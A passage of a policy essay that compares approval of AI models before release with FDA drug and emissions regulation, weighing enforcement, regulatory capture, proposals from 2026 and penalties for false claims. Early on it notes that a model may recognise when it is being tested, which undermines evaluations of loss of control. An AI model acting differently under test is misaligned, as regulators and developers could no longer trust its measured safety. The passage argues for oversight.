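They regard the lack of agreed measures of catastrophic risk and the difficulty of enforcement as the greatest obstacles. Testing has improved since 2024, and the UK institute's simulated networks provide something close to an endpoint for hacking ability. Loss of control has no such measure, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Without an agreed endpoint, a regulator who must approve or refuse a model will be guessing, and has more to fear from approving a dangerous model than from delaying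 a harmless one.

Developers replace their models faster than the FDA reviews a drug, which is another obstacle. Reviewing versions saved during training would help but would take many staff; Carpenter and Ezell point out that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its demands. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 31 per cent of their commitments to study them further.

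Opponents also fear that the agency would come to serve the companies it reviews. FDA officials' work with Biogen on aducanumab shows that this fear is reasonable. The risk may be greater in AI, where few people have the expertise and most of the best-paid jobs are at the developers. Approval from such an agency could reassure the public more than the evidence justified.

Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this makes approval impossible. The American government started in 1906 with the power to inspect drugs and remove them from sale. It began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, as clinical testing improved. Learning by stages is dangerous, though, if the first serious failure is an irreversible catastrophe.

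Proposals in 2026 differed mainly over who could stop a release. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares three of them. A draft bill in Congress would license private verifiers, who could alert attorneys general, who could then seek a court order against the developer. Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. OpenAI's plan gave the government only an advisory role. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, so it has an interest in describing a consensus in favor of its approach.

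Requiring a court order protects developers from arbitrary officials, but it means the government must prove the danger. Withholding approval, as the EPA and CARB did with Volkswagen's 2016 diesels, puts the burden of proof on the company.

### How far penalties and approval carry over

The penalties for false statements used in emissions and drug regulation carry over to AI developers' claims about measurements. An authority can show that a reported success rate was false if the developer had to state exactly what it measured and the authority can get the transcripts. The EU can demand records and impose fines large enough to matter, but it punishes false statements to the Commission and does not require developers to publish their safety results. The American states punish false statements to the public, but their fines are too small to deter a large developer and they have little power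 to obtain evidence. Larger fines would do little about claims that a model is "safe" or its risks "well managed", because a prosecutor would have to prove what the company believed.

The power to refuse a model for being too dangerous would be hard to apply for now, because regulators lack an agreed measure of danger for most of the risks they worry about. Refusing a release because the evidence is incomplete is much more practical. The FDA already screens drug applications for completeness before it reviews them, and a similar check of a model's test plan, transcripts and harness would not require such a measure. It would also give developers a reason to hand over records that they now share only by choice. A check applied only before sale would miss models that a company uses only internally, so a regulator would also have to apply it before extensive internal use.
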